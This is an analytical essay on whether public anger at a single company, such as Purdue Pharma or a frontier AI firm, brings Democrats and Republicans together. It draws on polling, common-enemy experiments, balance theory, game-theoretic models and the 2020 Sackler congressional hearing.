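# The Corporate Villain as a Common Enemy of Left and Right: From Purdue Pharma to AI Companies

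## What it means for a company to be the common enemy of left and right

Political campaigns in the United States often blame a public problem on a company or an industry. Campaigners have blamed the makers of opioid painkillers, brewers and distillers, cigarette companies and social media platforms. More recently they have blamed frontier AI companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, which build the most capable general-purpose AI models. Some of these campaigners hope to change the law and also expect that conservatives and progressives who agree on little else will agree about the company and then act together.

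Left and right do sometimes appear to share a corporate enemy. On 17 December 2020, two members of the Sackler family, which owned the opioid maker Purdue Pharma, testified by video link to the House Committee on Oversight and Reform. Jim Cooper, a Democrat from Tennessee, said he doubted there was a family in America "more evil than yours". James Comer of Kentucky, the committee's senior Republican, said that nobody in Congress was more pro-business than he was, but told the Sacklers that they were "bad actors" and that nothing excused their conduct. Comer also welcomed a hearing "where both sides actually agree", according to the official transcript, *The Role of Purdue Pharma and the Sackler Family* (2021).

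### Two predictions

One prediction, which we can call the coalition prediction, is that shared anger at a company leads to joint action. On this view, voters of both parties want the company punished, so a politician who defends it risks losing votes in either party. Legislators who cannot agree on taxes or immigration find one bill they can all vote for.

The protection prediction starts with how a company responds to attack. It has money, lobbyists and a strong reason to use both, and it doesn't need the support of both parties, since one can often block a bill. So it courts the party that already dislikes regulation. That party's leaders begin to defend the company, or at least to attack its critics, which signals to their supporters which side to take. Political scientists call this signal a party cue. The other party then has even more reason to attack the company, because doing so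 is also a way to attack its rivals. Many people still hate the company, but most of them now vote for the same party.

A company can be everyone's enemy at first and one party's client later, so a single poll or hearing cannot decide between the predictions. But there is a general reason to take the protection prediction seriously. In *A Brief Introduction to the Narrative Policy Framework*, Jones, McBeth and Shanahan (2022) observe that under the American two-party system many issues, once they become popular, "flatten out into a single dimension of left-right". Their example is the COVID-19 vaccines, which by late 2020 liberals viewed positively and conservatives negatively. They add that this does not happen to every issue. Still, campaigners who succeed in making an issue popular may also make it partisan.

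### The corporate villain frame

The Narrative Policy Framework is a method for studying political arguments as stories, with parts that researchers can identify and count. Jones and colleagues list three main kinds of character: victims, who are harmed or may be; villains, who are responsible for the harm; and heroes, who promise to end it. A plot connects the characters. The story's moral is usually a policy solution or a call to action.

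The corporate villain frame blames a public problem on the deliberate conduct of a named company or industry. "Greed" and "the system" are too vague to count as villains because nobody can sue them or vote to fine them. The conduct must also be deliberate, so an explosion at a chemical plant counts only if someone shows that the managers had read the warnings and ignored them. This is why members of both parties at the Sackler hearing kept asking what the family had known, and when.

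Other stories about the same harm put the blame elsewhere, and the hearing contained several of them:

- **The user.** Eleanor Holmes Norton, the Democratic delegate for the District of Columbia, read out a 2001 email in which David Sackler's father had written that "Abusers aren't victims." On that view the remedy lies with the person taking the drug.
- **A foreign country.** Carol Miller, a West Virginia Republican, spoke of fentanyl coming "out of China, Mexico, wherever", a story that leads to border enforcement and trade measures. Miller nevertheless blamed Purdue for much of the epidemic's early stage.
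- **The product or technology.** Clay Higgins, a Louisiana Republican and former police officer, recalled that OxyContin had a street reputation as "a one-dose addiction". So far this is a complaint about a pill. It became a complaint about a company when Higgins asked how Purdue could have promoted the pill as carrying a risk of addiction below one percent.

The same alternatives exist for AI. People can worry that AI will destroy jobs without blaming any company, or they can blame students who cheat with chatbots. If they see a Chinese laboratory as the villain, an American AI company can even become the hero.

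Campaigners have reasons to prefer a corporate villain to any of these. The social scientists James Jasper, Michael Young and Elke Zuern write in *Public Characters* (2020), quoted in The Narrative Transformation Lab's *Villain*, that villains "focus blame" and so turn anxiety and frustration into indignation and purpose. Four months before the November 2026 midterm elections, Ryan O'Donnell of the progressive polling firm Data for Progress told Common Dreams that effective populist messaging has to call out the actors who make Americans' lives worse, including "Big Tech and the billionaires behind it".

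That advice covers only the villain. The framework also includes a hero and a moral, and two audiences can agree on the villain but disagree about the hero and the moral. One wants a federal regulator to step in, while the other thinks federal regulators are part of the problem and would rather leave it to a jury.

### Four outcomes that "depolarizing" runs together

Advocates sometimes describe a campaign against a hated company as "depolarizing". The word can mean any of four things, and each needs its own evidence.

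*Shared blame* exists when voters or politicians of both parties hold the same company responsible for a harm. One survey question can establish it. *Shared remedy* exists when the same people also support the same law, settlement or penalty. The evidence for it is votes on a bill, signatures on a settlement, or a poll that describes a specific measure and what it would do.

*Affective polarization* is dislike and distrust between supporters of opposing parties, as distinct from disagreement about policy. Pollsters often measure it with a "feeling thermometer", on which people rate a group from 0 (very cold) to 100 (very warm). If a common enemy reconciles left and right, Democrats and Republicans should rate each other more warmly afterwards. *Industry alignment* is how far an industry's money and political allies are concentrated in one party. Researchers can gauge it from donation records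 and from which politicians defend the industry when it is in trouble.

These can differ widely, as an invented example shows. Suppose Carrow Chemical let solvent leak into a river valley's wells for ten years and hid the test results. An advocacy group buys advertisements that name the company and its chief executive. Before the advertisements, 65% of the state's Democrats and 40% of its Republicans hold Carrow mainly responsible for the poisoned water. Afterwards, the figures are 80% and 75%. The gap has narrowed from 25 points to 5, so the group's pollster can truthfully report that the campaign has brought the parties together.

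Then the legislature meets. Democrats propose a new state inspectorate, funded by a tax on chemical producers. Republicans propose to prosecute the executives and make it easier for residents to sue. Neither bill attracts votes from the other side, and both fail. At the next election each party runs advertisements accusing the other of protecting Carrow, and the average rating that partisans give the opposing party drops from 25 degrees to 21. Carrow's executives fear the tax and the inspectors more than the lawsuits, so the company, which used to split its donations evenly, now gives 90 percent of them to Republicans. The campaign has achieved shared blame but failed on the other three outcomes, and it has made two of them worse.

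In 2022 Gallup found that 68% of Democrats and 53% of Republicans were dissatisfied with the size and influence of major corporations and wanted them to have less power. The parties did not agree in the same way about government regulation of business, so majorities in both can want weaker corporations without agreeing on who should weaken them. Anger at a company also does not replace anger at the other party. The Republicans' summary of the Sackler hearing, the House Committee on Oversight and Reform's *Opioid Epidemic Hearing Wrap Up* (2020), condemned Purdue's marketing and, in the next sentence, condemned the Democrats for holding the hearing during settlement talks.

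Purdue Pharma, the alcohol and tobacco industries, the Big Tech platforms and the AI companies each need to be judged on all four outcomes, because success on one is weak evidence of success on another.

### Why the alliance became conceivable

For most of the past half-century, conservatives did not generally see big business as an enemy. Gallup's *Republican Confidence in Big Business Remains Scarce* (2023) reports that from 1973 to 2020, an average of 33% of Republicans had high confidence in big business and 21% had low confidence. The share with high confidence was still 39% in 2018, but by 2023 it had fallen to 18%, the lowest on record.

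Other survey questions show the same decline. Gallup found that 57% of Republicans were satisfied with the size and influence of major corporations in January 2020, and 31% a year later. The Pew Research Center, a nonpartisan polling organization, asks whether large corporations have a positive effect on the country. According to figures collected by the Institute for Public Relations, the share of Republicans who thought so fell from 54% in 2019 to 26% in 2022, while the share of Democrats rose from 23% to 25%. The parties converged almost entirely because Republicans changed their views.

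Gallup did not test why Republicans turned against big business, but it pointed to three developments from around the same time: company policies on COVID-19 vaccination, corporate support for racial justice initiatives after the death of George Floyd, and the decision of some social media platforms to block Donald Trump in January 2021. If these were the causes, Republicans were angry that companies had sided against them politically. Democrats had distrusted big business since long before these events, so their reasons must have been largely different.

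The convergence did not last. The table shows net confidence in big business, which is the percentage of people with high confidence minus the percentage with little or none. The 2026 column is calculated from the party breakdowns in Gallup's *June Wave 1* (2026).

| | Long-run average | June 2023 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Republicans | +12 | −17 | +11 |
| Independents | −13 | −33 | −38 |
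| Democrats | −15 | −32 | −53 |

In Gallup's 2026 survey, 31% of Republicans, 16% of independents and 8% of Democrats had high confidence in big business. Gallup interviewed only 1,001 adults, so the figures for each party are rough, but the 28-point swing among Republicans is too large to be explained by sampling error. Republican confidence in big business is now almost the same as it was before 2020.

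Republicans' opinion of big business has not fully recovered. Gallup's *Image of Capitalism Slips to 54% in U.S.* (2025) used a different question and found that 60% of Republicans had a positive view of big business in August 2025, well below the 78% of 2019 but still far above the 17% of Democrats. A coalition against corporate power in general had much better prospects in 2022 than it has now.

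The most likely explanation is a change of president. Gallup's *Confidence in U.S. Institutions Remains Near All-Time Low* reports that Americans' confidence in institutions now varies with who holds power, and that the gap between the parties is at a record high in Trump's second term. Brookings' *Historic polarization and historic lows in satisfaction with government* (2026) finds that Democrats' satisfaction with the size and influence of corporations held at about 20% from 2012 to 2024, then fell to 9% as corporate chief executives took posts in the Trump administration. Axios (2026) reports that 37% of Americans named big business as the biggest future threat to the country at the end of 2025, up from 26% in 2016. Big business ranked behind big government but ahead of big labor, and the increase since 2016 came from Democrats and independents.

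This evidence fits the protection prediction, at least for business as a whole. It is more compatible with the coalition prediction when the target is a single firm, because a conservative can condemn one company as a bad actor without turning against the rest. Comer condemned Purdue while saying he sided with business 99 percent of the time.

### The populist right and the progressive left

Any left-right alliance against a company would have to draw first on the populist right and the progressive left. The populist right consists of conservatives who see large corporations, as well as government, as an elite hostile to ordinary people. The progressive left consists of Democrats and their allies who want to curb corporate power through regulation, antitrust law and taxes.

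Pew's 2021 political typology sorted Americans into nine groups by their political views. The Populist Right made up 11% of the public and the Progressive Left 6%, as WFDD reported. In Pew Research Center's *Populist Right*, 82% of the conservative group said that large corporations had a negative impact on the country, 87% said that the economic system unfairly favored powerful interests, and 56% wanted higher taxes on large businesses. Only the Progressive Left was more critical of corporations. But 87% of the Populist Right also called government "almost always wasteful and inefficient", and 77% thought it was doing too many things better left to businesses and individuals. People in this group might therefore support taxing a corporation but oppose a new agency to supervise it.

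Progressives object to concentrated wealth itself, and they trust government to do something about it. Pew Research Center's *Leftward Progressives* (2026) describes the most left-wing group in a new version of Pew's typology. In that group, 92% say the economic system is unfair, 82% say it is bad for the country for some people to have a billion dollars or more, and 63% think being extremely rich is morally wrong. The group also wants government to provide more services to more people.

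Pew's new typology has no Populist Right. Among its four right-leaning clusters, the share who call the economic system unfair ranges from 37% down to 16% for the "No Apologies Right". Straight Arrow's *Not red or blue* reports that many people in this group would have counted as Populist Right five years earlier. Only 4% of the group think billionaires are bad for the country. Pew draws new clusters each time and has reworded the question about fairness, so these figures don't show how many conservatives changed their minds. Still, the right-leaning voters an anti-corporate campaign most needs were easier to find in 2021.

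Opinion of AI companies has also split by party. In the Axios Harris poll of corporate reputations, Republicans and Democrats viewed them about equally in 2024. Two years later, almost no Democrats viewed them favorably, while Republicans' opinion of them had improved (The Washington Times, 2026).

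## Why a common enemy might unite rivals, and what experiments have found

The hope that a hated company will reconcile Democrats and Republicans is a version of an old idea, that a common enemy unites rivals. *An Online experiment during the 2020 US–Iran crisis* (Jahani, Gallagher and colleagues, 2022) traces it to a Sanskrit treatise on warfare from the fourth century BC. Modern researchers have proposed several reasons why it might be true, and each requires the enemy to have a different effect. According to one, a common enemy changes whom people count as "us". According to another, people stay as selfish as before, but the enemy gives them more to lose by leaving the work to someone else. A third holds that people find it uncomfortable to be hostile to someone who shares their enemy, and that one of these hostilities eventually ends.

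### Who counts as "us"

In the summer of 1954 the social psychologist Muzafer Sherif took 22 boys, aged about eleven, to a camp at Robbers Cave State Park in Oklahoma. They arrived in two groups, which called themselves the Eagles and the Rattlers, and for the first days neither group knew about the other. Sherif's staff then had the groups compete in a tournament with prizes only for the winners. Soon the boys were burning each other's flags and raiding each other's cabins. Bringing them together for meals did not help, because they threw food.

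A series of problems that took both groups to solve did help. The water supply failed, and all the boys had to search for the fault. A truck would not start, so they pulled it together with a rope. By the end, many had friends in the other group, and most wanted to ride home on the same bus.

Sherif tried using a common enemy in a 1949 camp study, in which boys from two hostile groups played softball together against an outside team. Hostility between the groups eased for a while, but Sherif thought poorly of the method because it settled a small conflict by starting a bigger one. In his later Robbers Cave study, which people often cite as proof that a common enemy unites rivals, the boys mainly shared a task.

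The common ingroup identity model, which Samuel Gaertner, John Dovidio and colleagues set out in 1993, offers an explanation for both camps. People favor members of their own group. If an Eagle starts to think of a Rattler as a fellow camper, the Rattler gets some of the goodwill that Eagles have for each other. A shared task can lead two groups to see themselves as one, and so can a common enemy, by giving both an outsider to oppose.

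Felicitas Flade, a psychologist at the University of Mainz, tested this step with Yechiel Klar and Roland Imhoff in 2019, and summarized the results for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology (SPSP). Participants saw statements from several speakers, each shown with the speaker's face or name. The speakers belonged to two visible categories: Black and white, male and female, or Jewish and Arab. Some participants saw the speakers discuss daily life, and others saw them discuss a common threat such as terrorism or disease. All participants then had to recall who had said what.

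Someone who attributes one Arab speaker's remark to another Arab speaker has probably remembered only that the speaker was Arab. Participants made fewer of these within-category mistakes when the speakers were discussing a common threat, which suggests that they were paying less attention to the categories. The speakers did not have to like each other or cooperate for this to happen. It happened even when the participants were Israeli Jews and Arabs and the discussion was about their own conflict.

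This is good evidence that a shared threat can make onlookers less likely to sort people by social category. It is weaker evidence about Democrats and Republicans facing a company. Flade measured memory, and a person can stop sorting people by category without liking them any better. The categories were race, gender and ethnicity, not party. The threat was also a disease, which has no lobbyists to defend it, as a company can.

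A wider identity can also fail to unite people or make relations worse. Jahani and colleagues describe an experiment in which the political scientist Samara Klar encouraged Republican and Democratic women to think of themselves as women, and their bias against the other party grew. Karl Dach-Gruschow and Ying-yi Hong found that a common identity as Americans did not bring Black and white Americans together after Hurricane Katrina. One explanation is that the wider identity has to mean the same thing to both sides. If Republican and Democratic women disagree about what women want, thinking of themselves as women reminds them of that disagreement.

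An anti-corporate campaign faces the same problem when it appeals to "ordinary people". It can invite left and right to see themselves as the public a company has cheated, but the two sides may picture that public differently.

### When one side's defection is enough

The second explanation doesn't require anyone to think or feel differently. In *Cooperation and the common enemy effect*, the economists De Jaegher and Hoyer (2012) model two players who share something valuable and must each decide whether to contribute to its defense. The model varies only the attacker, so the players remain equally selfish.

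Suppose the shared resource is worth 4 to each player and a player who defends gives up 3. In the first version, the threat is natural, like a flood or an accident. It strikes one of the two players at random, and if that player hasn't defended, both lose the resource. One defender therefore saves the resource half the time, which is worth 2 to each player on average. Two defenders always save it, which is worth 4 to each, so each defender adds 2 per player whether or not the other defends.

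In the second version, an intelligent enemy sees which side has no defense before attacking it. One side defending alone is now useless, because the enemy attacks the other, so the total defense equals the smaller of the two efforts. The table shows what each player ends up with after paying for any defense.

| | Natural threat | Enemy who strikes the weakest |
|---|---|---|
| Both defend | 1 each | 1 each |
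| Only one defends | Defender −1, other player 2 | Defender −3, other player 0 |
| Neither defends | 0 each | 0 each |

Against the natural threat, you always do better by shirking. If your partner defends, you get 2 by shirking and 1 by joining in. If your partner shirks, you get 0 by shirking and −1 by defending alone. So neither of you defends and both get 0, although you would each have got 1 by defending together. This is a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which self-interest leaves both players worse off than if they had cooperated.

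The intelligent enemy removes the temptation to shirk. If your partner defends, you now get 0 for shirking and 1 for joining in, so you join in. De Jaegher and Hoyer point out that, oddly, the players can do better against an intelligent enemy than against chance, because the enemy enforces their cooperation by punishing anyone who shirks.

But cooperation isn't guaranteed in the second game, which is a stag hunt. The name comes from a story in which two hunters can catch a stag together or settle for a hare apiece. Waiting for the stag makes sense only if your partner is waiting too. With the numbers above, a player who defends gains 1 if the partner also defends and loses 3 if not, so defending is worthwhile only if the player is at least 75% sure that the partner will defend. Democrats and Republicans in Congress are seldom that sure of each other. In laboratory versions of such games,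 players often fail to coordinate. Two sets of experiments that De Jaegher and Hoyer cite found that players coordinated more often when their group was competing against another group for a higher payoff.

An enemy can even prevent cooperation that would otherwise have happened. If the cost of defense falls from 3 to 1, each player defends against a natural threat whatever the other does, because even a lone defender gains 1. Against the intelligent enemy a lone defender loses 1, so two players who distrust each other may both do nothing. De Jaegher and Hoyer give the example of neighbors with cheap fire alarms. An alarm is worth buying against accidental fires even if nobody else on the street has one, but if an arsonist is choosing houses without alarms, a single alarm only sends the arsonist to another house.

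In the model, leaders also have a motive to talk about enemies. If the players cannot tell which threat they face, then with a cost of 3 they can still cooperate as long as they think a natural threat is less than 50% likely. A government that wants them to cooperate therefore does better by letting them believe they face an enemy than by telling them the threat is a flood. Campaigners who want both parties to act have a similar reason to blame a harm on a company's decisions rather than on technological change in general.

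Legislation resembles the second game in that either party can usually stop a bill, because most bills need 60 of the US Senate's 100 votes to end debate. A company under attack therefore needs to persuade only one party, and it can focus on the one whose commitment is weaker, much as the enemy in the model looks for the missing defense.

In the model, a party that gives way loses the shared resource along with everyone else, but a real company can offer that party something in return, such as donations, jobs in a swing district or help against the other party. Suppose the offer is worth 2 to a party that breaks ranks alone. Deserting an ally is now worth 2 and standing firm is worth 1, so the prisoner's dilemma returns. An alliance survives such offers only if they are worth less than the gain from the alliance, or if voters punish the party that accepts. Both predictions about corporate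 enemies fit this game. They differ in that the coalition prediction depends on the punishment being large, while the protection prediction depends on the reward being larger.

### The enemy of my enemy

*Common-Enemy Effects*, De Jaegher's 2021 review of theories about common enemies, sorts the game-theoretic work into four strands, one of which formalizes the saying that the enemy of my enemy is my friend. The psychologist Fritz Heider began to develop the psychological theory behind this saying in 1946. If two enemies share a third enemy, each of them helps one of its enemies by hurting the other. Heider thought people find such arrangements uncomfortable and tend to change them.

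Dorwin Cartwright and Frank Harary expressed this in simple mathematics in 1956. In their model, three parties are the corners of a triangle, and each side is marked plus for friendship or minus for hostility. If the product of the three signs is positive, the triangle is balanced and should last. If it is negative, the triangle is unbalanced and at least one relationship is under pressure to change.

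When left, right and industry all dislike one another, the product of three minuses is a minus, so the triangle is unbalanced. Changing any one of the signs balances it:

| Left and right | Left and industry | Right and industry | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| − | − | − | Unbalanced: everyone is hostile to everyone |
| + | − | − | Balanced: left and right unite against the industry |
| − | + | − | Balanced: the industry sides with the left |
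| − | − | + | Balanced: the industry sides with the right |

So the theory predicts that something will change, but not necessarily that left and right will unite. In two of the three possible outcomes, one side becomes the industry's ally instead. People who say "the enemy of my enemy is my friend" tend to have left and right uniting in mind, but the saying applies just as well to a Republican who warms to a company because Democrats are attacking it.

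The theory doesn't predict which of the three signs is easiest to change, because it records whether people are friends or enemies and not how strongly they feel. But survey data suggest that views of business can change faster than feelings between the parties. *Megastudy testing 25 treatments to reduce antidemocratic attitudes and partisan animosity* (Voelkel, Stagnaro, Chu and colleagues, 2024) cites data in which Americans' animosity toward the opposing party rose by 21.9 points on a 100-point scale between 1978 and 2016, or about 0.6 points a year. Republicans' confidence in big business recovered from its 2023 low in three years. The two scales measure different things, but a party's view of business can evidently reverse between one election and the next, while dislike between the parties has built up over decades. An industry also has money to spend on changing its own relations with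 each side, and little reason to spend any on improving relations between its critics.

A common enemy may not change how rivals feel about each other at all. In 1967 the sociologist James Davis proposed a looser rule, under which people can form more than two hostile camps. The rule still forbids triangles with exactly one hostile relationship, since two friends of the same person should not be enemies, but it allows three mutual enemies to stay that way. Under this rule, left and right can keep hating both a company and each other indefinitely.

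### Partisans and a foreign enemy

Jahani and colleagues tested the idea on American partisans. Between October 2019 and January 2020, they recruited 1,670 people who identified as Republicans or Democrats and randomly assigned each to read one of three news articles. The first, a neutral comparison, described early human drawings that archaeologists had found in South Africa. The second was about Fourth of July celebrations, to remind readers that they were Americans without mentioning an enemy. The third reported that Russia, Iran and China were conspiring against American military and political interests. All three came from Reuters, which Republicans and Democrats trust about equally, and the researchers had picked them from 43 candidates after testing how readers of both parties responded.

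Participants then estimated what percentage of immigrants between 2011 and 2015 were college educated, and they earned more for a more accurate answer. After a first guess, each saw another guess that supposedly came from a supporter of the opposing party. It actually came from a bot that always answered about 50 percentage points away. Participants could then revise their own guess. How far they moved toward the bot's answer measured how willing they were to learn from a political opponent when money was at stake.

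Reading about a common enemy, in the article on Russia, Iran and China, did not make members of either party move significantly further toward the other side. Democrats showed no significant difference between the articles. Republicans who had read about the enemy moved significantly less toward the supposed Democrat than Republicans who had read about the cave art. The Fourth of July article had no such effect, so the difference seems to have come from reading about an enemy rather than from being reminded of being American.

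On 3 January 2020, while the study was under way, US forces killed the Iranian general Qassim Suleimani in Iraq, and many people expected war. Republicans who took part after the killing learned even less from the bot than those who had taken part before, whichever article they read. Jahani and colleagues treat the killing as a natural experiment, because it was an outside event that made one of the enemies in their article more prominent.

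They explain the result by who each side thinks belongs to the nation. In a 2014 Pew survey, 36% of Republicans saw Democrats as a threat to the nation's well-being, and 27% of Democrats saw Republicans that way. A foreign enemy may remind people with this view of the Americans who seem to be on its side, rather than make them think "we Americans must stick together". After Suleimani's death, prominent Republicans accused Democrats of mourning him. A survey at the end of the experiment fits this explanation. Republicans who had read about the enemy identified more strongly as American than those who had read the neutral article, but they did not identify any more with Democrats. Democrats who had read about the enemy identified less strongly as American.

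The randomized result deserves more weight than the natural experiment. People who joined the study after 3 January may have differed from those who joined earlier, and Donald Trump's first impeachment trial, which opened in the Senate on 16 January, also set the parties against each other, as Suleimani's death had. But the randomized comparison between the enemy article and the neutral one is based on only 314 Republicans, and the task concerned immigration, on which Republicans may have had particular reason to distrust a Democrat's figures. Jahani and colleagues also report that the most partisan tenth of Republicans learned least from the bot, but that comparison combines all three articles, so it doesn't show that the enemy article affected them most.

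The study also differs from a campaign against a company in two important ways. The enemy was foreign, and the outcome was willingness to use an opponent's information, which is related to affective polarization but is not the same as warmth. Still, the explanation easily applies to companies, since partisans can accuse the other party of taking a company's money just as they can accuse it of being soft on Iran. The Republicans' summary of the Sackler hearing came close to making that accusation when it attacked Purdue and the Democrats together.

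Later work on foreign threats has mostly been discouraging, though less so than Jahani's. *Us And Them* (2025), an article in the Journal of Conflict Resolution, reports a series of preregistered survey experiments, in which the analysis was planned in advance. Vivid foreign threats did not reduce polarization on their own, and the article argues that leaders of both parties must also agree about the threat. China is a useful test because politicians of both parties already treat it as a rival, including in AI. When nonpartisan experts warned Americans about China, Democrats and Republicans moved closer together on how threatening they considered it. When the same warning came from the Trump administration, they moved further apart. Neither version made them noticeably warmer toward the opposing party. However, reminding Americans of Russia's invasion of Ukraine has moderately reduced hostility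 between partisans.

The difference between the two warnings about China reflects a party cue. It implies that a single prominent defender of a company, or even a single prominent critic, could weaken a coalition against it if voters associate that person with one party.

### The superrich and the news media as villains

The closest experiments to an anti-corporate campaign come from the Strengthening Democracy Challenge, a competition to find ways of improving Americans' democratic attitudes. Voelkel and colleagues received 252 proposals from academics and activists, chose 25 and tested them on 32,059 Democrats and Republicans. They measured partisan animosity on a scale from 0 to 100 by averaging how participants rated the other party on a feeling thermometer and how they divided 50 cents with a stranger who supported it. People who received no treatment scored 68.1 and gave the stranger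 17.6 cents on average.

Of the 25 treatments, 23 significantly reduced animosity, and the average reduction across all 25 was 5 points. Two of the treatments involved a common enemy. Because nearly every treatment worked, the setting was favorable for testing that idea.

The first enemy was the superrich. Participants watched a video arguing that economic interests unite most Americans across party lines. It also argued that the superrich, whatever their politics, have more in common with each other than with anyone else, because they live longer, donate more to politicians and get their children into elite schools. Participants then wrote what they thought of the video.

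The video reduced animosity by 1.19 points, according to tables in an earlier draft, Voelkel, Stagnaro and colleagues (2022), *Megastudy Identifying Successful Interventions to Strengthen Americans' Democratic Attitudes*. Only two of the 25 treatments did worse. The researchers included a short text on the three branches of government as a comparison, not expecting it to reduce animosity, but it did so by 1.77 points. The video's effect was about 1.7 points among Democrats and 0.6 among Republicans, a difference that could be due to chance. The video did not increase people's support for the parties working together.

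This result is unpromising for the idea that economic resentment could bring the parties together, especially since the draft dates from August 2022, when Republicans' opinion of big business was already close to its low point. But the superrich are an imperfect stand-in for a company. The video described their advantages more than any wrongdoing, and it didn't show viewers which of them to prosecute. A video about executives who hid a particular danger might have provoked a stronger reaction, though that would not necessarily have made viewers feel warmer toward the other party.

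The second enemy, the news media, produced a different result. Participants read that news organizations stir up division and outrage to enlarge their audiences. They saw evidence that people who follow more news have a more exaggerated picture of the other side. They also learned that most Democrats and Republicans belong to an "exhausted majority" tired of political conflict, and they wrote advice for others on resisting the media's influence. Animosity fell by 10.22 points, the second-largest reduction in the study, with similar drops among Republicans and Democrats.

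On its face, the corporate villain frame worked. Partisans on both sides liked each other more after reading the text, which blamed an industry for deliberately harming the public for profit. A supporter of the coalition prediction could reasonably argue that the text succeeded where the superrich video failed because the text had a clear villain and the video had a vague one.

A better explanation, however, is that the text accused the media of making Americans hate each other by misrepresenting the other side. Anyone who accepts this accusation has already accepted that the other side is not as bad as it looks. But a reader can believe that a drug company lied about addiction, or that an AI company ignored its own safety tests, and still think the other party is terrible.

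The study's data support this reading. Voelkel and colleagues estimated how much of each treatment's effect came through changes in particular attitudes. For the text about the media, seeing the other party's supporters as more similar to oneself accounted for 37% of the effect, and feeling more empathy toward them accounted for 30%. Feeling united against a common enemy accounted for about 2%, and for almost none of the effect of the other successful treatments. These estimates are correlational and the attitudes overlap, but the gap between 37% and 2% is too large to dismiss easily.

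The other leading treatments had no villain. A video of British people with opposing views building a friendship reduced animosity by 10.47 points. A text about Americans' shared commitment to democracy, which also told participants that most members of the two parties reject violence, reduced it by 9.20 points. These results fit the common ingroup identity model, but they suggest that the shared identity is what reduces animosity and that an enemy isn't necessary. They also fit the findings of Jahani and colleagues, whose article about the Fourth of July did no harm, while the one about an enemy did.

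Even the large effects faded. About two weeks later, Voelkel and colleagues again questioned people who had received ten of the treatments that had reduced animosity, and six of the treatments still had a significant effect. On average, about a third of the original reduction remained. A real campaign repeats its message for months, which might preserve the effect better than a single viewing, but it also meets opposition that the study's participants did not encounter. People who read the text about the media also became slightly more willing to support undemocratic practices by their own party.

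Much of the research on anti-elite messages is designed to find out whether they win votes. The Center for Working-Class Politics, a research group on the American left, has shown working-class voters pairs of invented candidates, some of whom blame economic elites, and asked which they would vote for. This method suits that purpose, but it cannot show whether a message improves relations between the parties. A message that helps a Democrat beat a Republican might easily worsen them.

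None of these experiments tested whether accusing a particular company of a particular harm changes how Democrats and Republicans feel about each other. A simple experiment could test this with three groups. The first would read that a named company had hidden evidence of a danger, the second would read about the same danger with nobody to blame, and the third would read something unrelated. All participants would then rate the company, the other party and a specific bill. Half of the first group should also read that a leader of one party had defended the company, because someone in politics usually defends an accused company.

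## Purdue Pharma and the Sackler family

Without such an experiment, the best evidence comes from real campaigns. The campaign against Purdue Pharma is the most favorable case for the coalition prediction, because Purdue twice admitted crimes in court and opioids had killed people in every state. If left and right both blamed Purdue and still did not agree on a remedy, they are unlikely to agree on one for companies whose guilt is in dispute.

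### What Purdue did and who made it notorious

The Sackler family had owned Purdue for more than forty years when the company began selling OxyContin, a slow-release form of the opioid oxycodone, in 1996. At an event to rally the sales force that year, Richard Sackler, later the company's president, called for a "blizzard of prescriptions", according to PBS's *A criminal sentence for OxyContin maker Purdue Pharma clears the way*. Purdue told doctors that the drug was less addictive than other painkillers. It also took advantage of many doctors' mistaken belief that oxycodone was weaker than morphine, which led them to prescribe OxyContin early and for pain unrelated to cancer. In a 1997 email, one executive warned against changing that belief in promotional material. Richard Sackler forwarded the email to a senior colleague with a note of approval.

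In 2007 Purdue and three of its executives pleaded guilty in federal court to misleading marketing, and the company paid more than $600 million. Sales then rose from about $1 billion in 2007 to over $3 billion in 2010, according to figures that Kelly Armstrong, a North Dakota Republican, read out at the 2020 hearing. Between 2008 and 2018 the family took about $10.7 billion out of the company, nearly half of which went to taxes.

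Purdue pleaded guilty to three more felonies in November 2020. Mulvihill (2026) reports in *OxyContin maker Purdue Pharma set to dissolve* that the company admitted falsely telling the Drug Enforcement Administration that it had an effective program to keep its pills off the black market. It also admitted paying doctors, through speaking fees, to prescribe its drugs, and paying a medical records company to send doctors information that encouraged more opioid prescriptions. The penalties totaled $8.3 billion, but the federal government agreed to collect only $225 million if Purdue settled with the states, local governments and tribes suing it. Prosecutors have never charged a member of the Sackler family.

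Nobody directed the campaign against the company. Some of its first members were bereaved parents such as Alexis Pleus of upstate New York, who went on to run a group called Truth Pharm after her son Jeff died of an overdose in 2014. A Colorado man whose brother had first taken OxyContin after dental work made an online map where families posted more than 2,500 accounts of addiction. The photographer Nan Goldin, who had been addicted to OxyContin, founded the group PAIN, which protested in museums that displayed the Sackler name. The group persuaded the Metropolitan Museum of Art and the Guggenheim, among others, to take the name down, according to Artnet News' *Sacklers get immunity in $6 billion opioid settlement*. Beth Macy's *Dopesick* and Patrick Radden Keefe's *Empire of Pain* brought the story to many readers.

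State attorneys general sued Purdue much as their predecessors had sued the tobacco companies. Maura Healey of Massachusetts, a Democrat, filed the first state lawsuit against individual Sacklers. The lawsuits probably did more for the campaign than any protest, because they made the company's internal emails public. Many Democrats quoted these emails in their questions at the 2020 hearing.

### What the two parties agreed on in December 2020

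Jim Cooper, a Democrat, and James Comer, a Republican, were typical of the committee in how harshly they condemned the family that day. The Hill's *Sackler family points fingers at Purdue Pharma during House hearing on opioids* reported that the scorn "was bipartisan." Members of both parties also complained of the same injustice.

In the transcript of the House Committee on Oversight and Reform, it is sometimes hard to tell a speaker's party from what they said. Armstrong, a former criminal defense lawyer, said that a client who sold five OxyContin pills on the street would face a mandatory ten years in federal prison. Rashida Tlaib, a Michigan Democrat on the left of her party, said that anyone who flooded her district with opioids would be in jail. Comer said that Kentuckians in prison for drug crimes had forfeited their assets, while the Sacklers remained one of the richest families in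 America. Peter Welch, a Vermont Democrat, compared the family to the Mexican drug trafficker El Chapo, from whom the government was seeking $12 billion.

The two parties in Congress rarely agree this fully on whom to blame. But The Hill also observed that the hearing turned up little new information and was mostly a public flogging. It required little of the committee's members, who didn't have to vote on anything.

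Members disagreed about what should happen next. Comer supported holding the hearing but had asked the Democratic chairwoman, Carolyn Maloney, to wait until January. Purdue was in settlement talks, and according to the mediator, nobody involved wanted a hearing during them. Comer feared that a hearing at that point would delay the settlement and leave victims with less. Many Democrats objected to the settlement itself. Jamie Raskin of Maryland submitted a letter from state attorneys general opposing the part of the plan that would turn Purdue into a public-benefit company that still sold OxyContin. In a statement that Maloney put into the record, Healey called such a business offensive.

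Comer's view only partly matched his party's. Later in the hearing he complained that the family had offered creditors "just $3 billion" and said it was unacceptable for the Sacklers to use bankruptcy to stay rich. A year earlier, Democratic attorneys general had given much the same reason for rejecting that offer.

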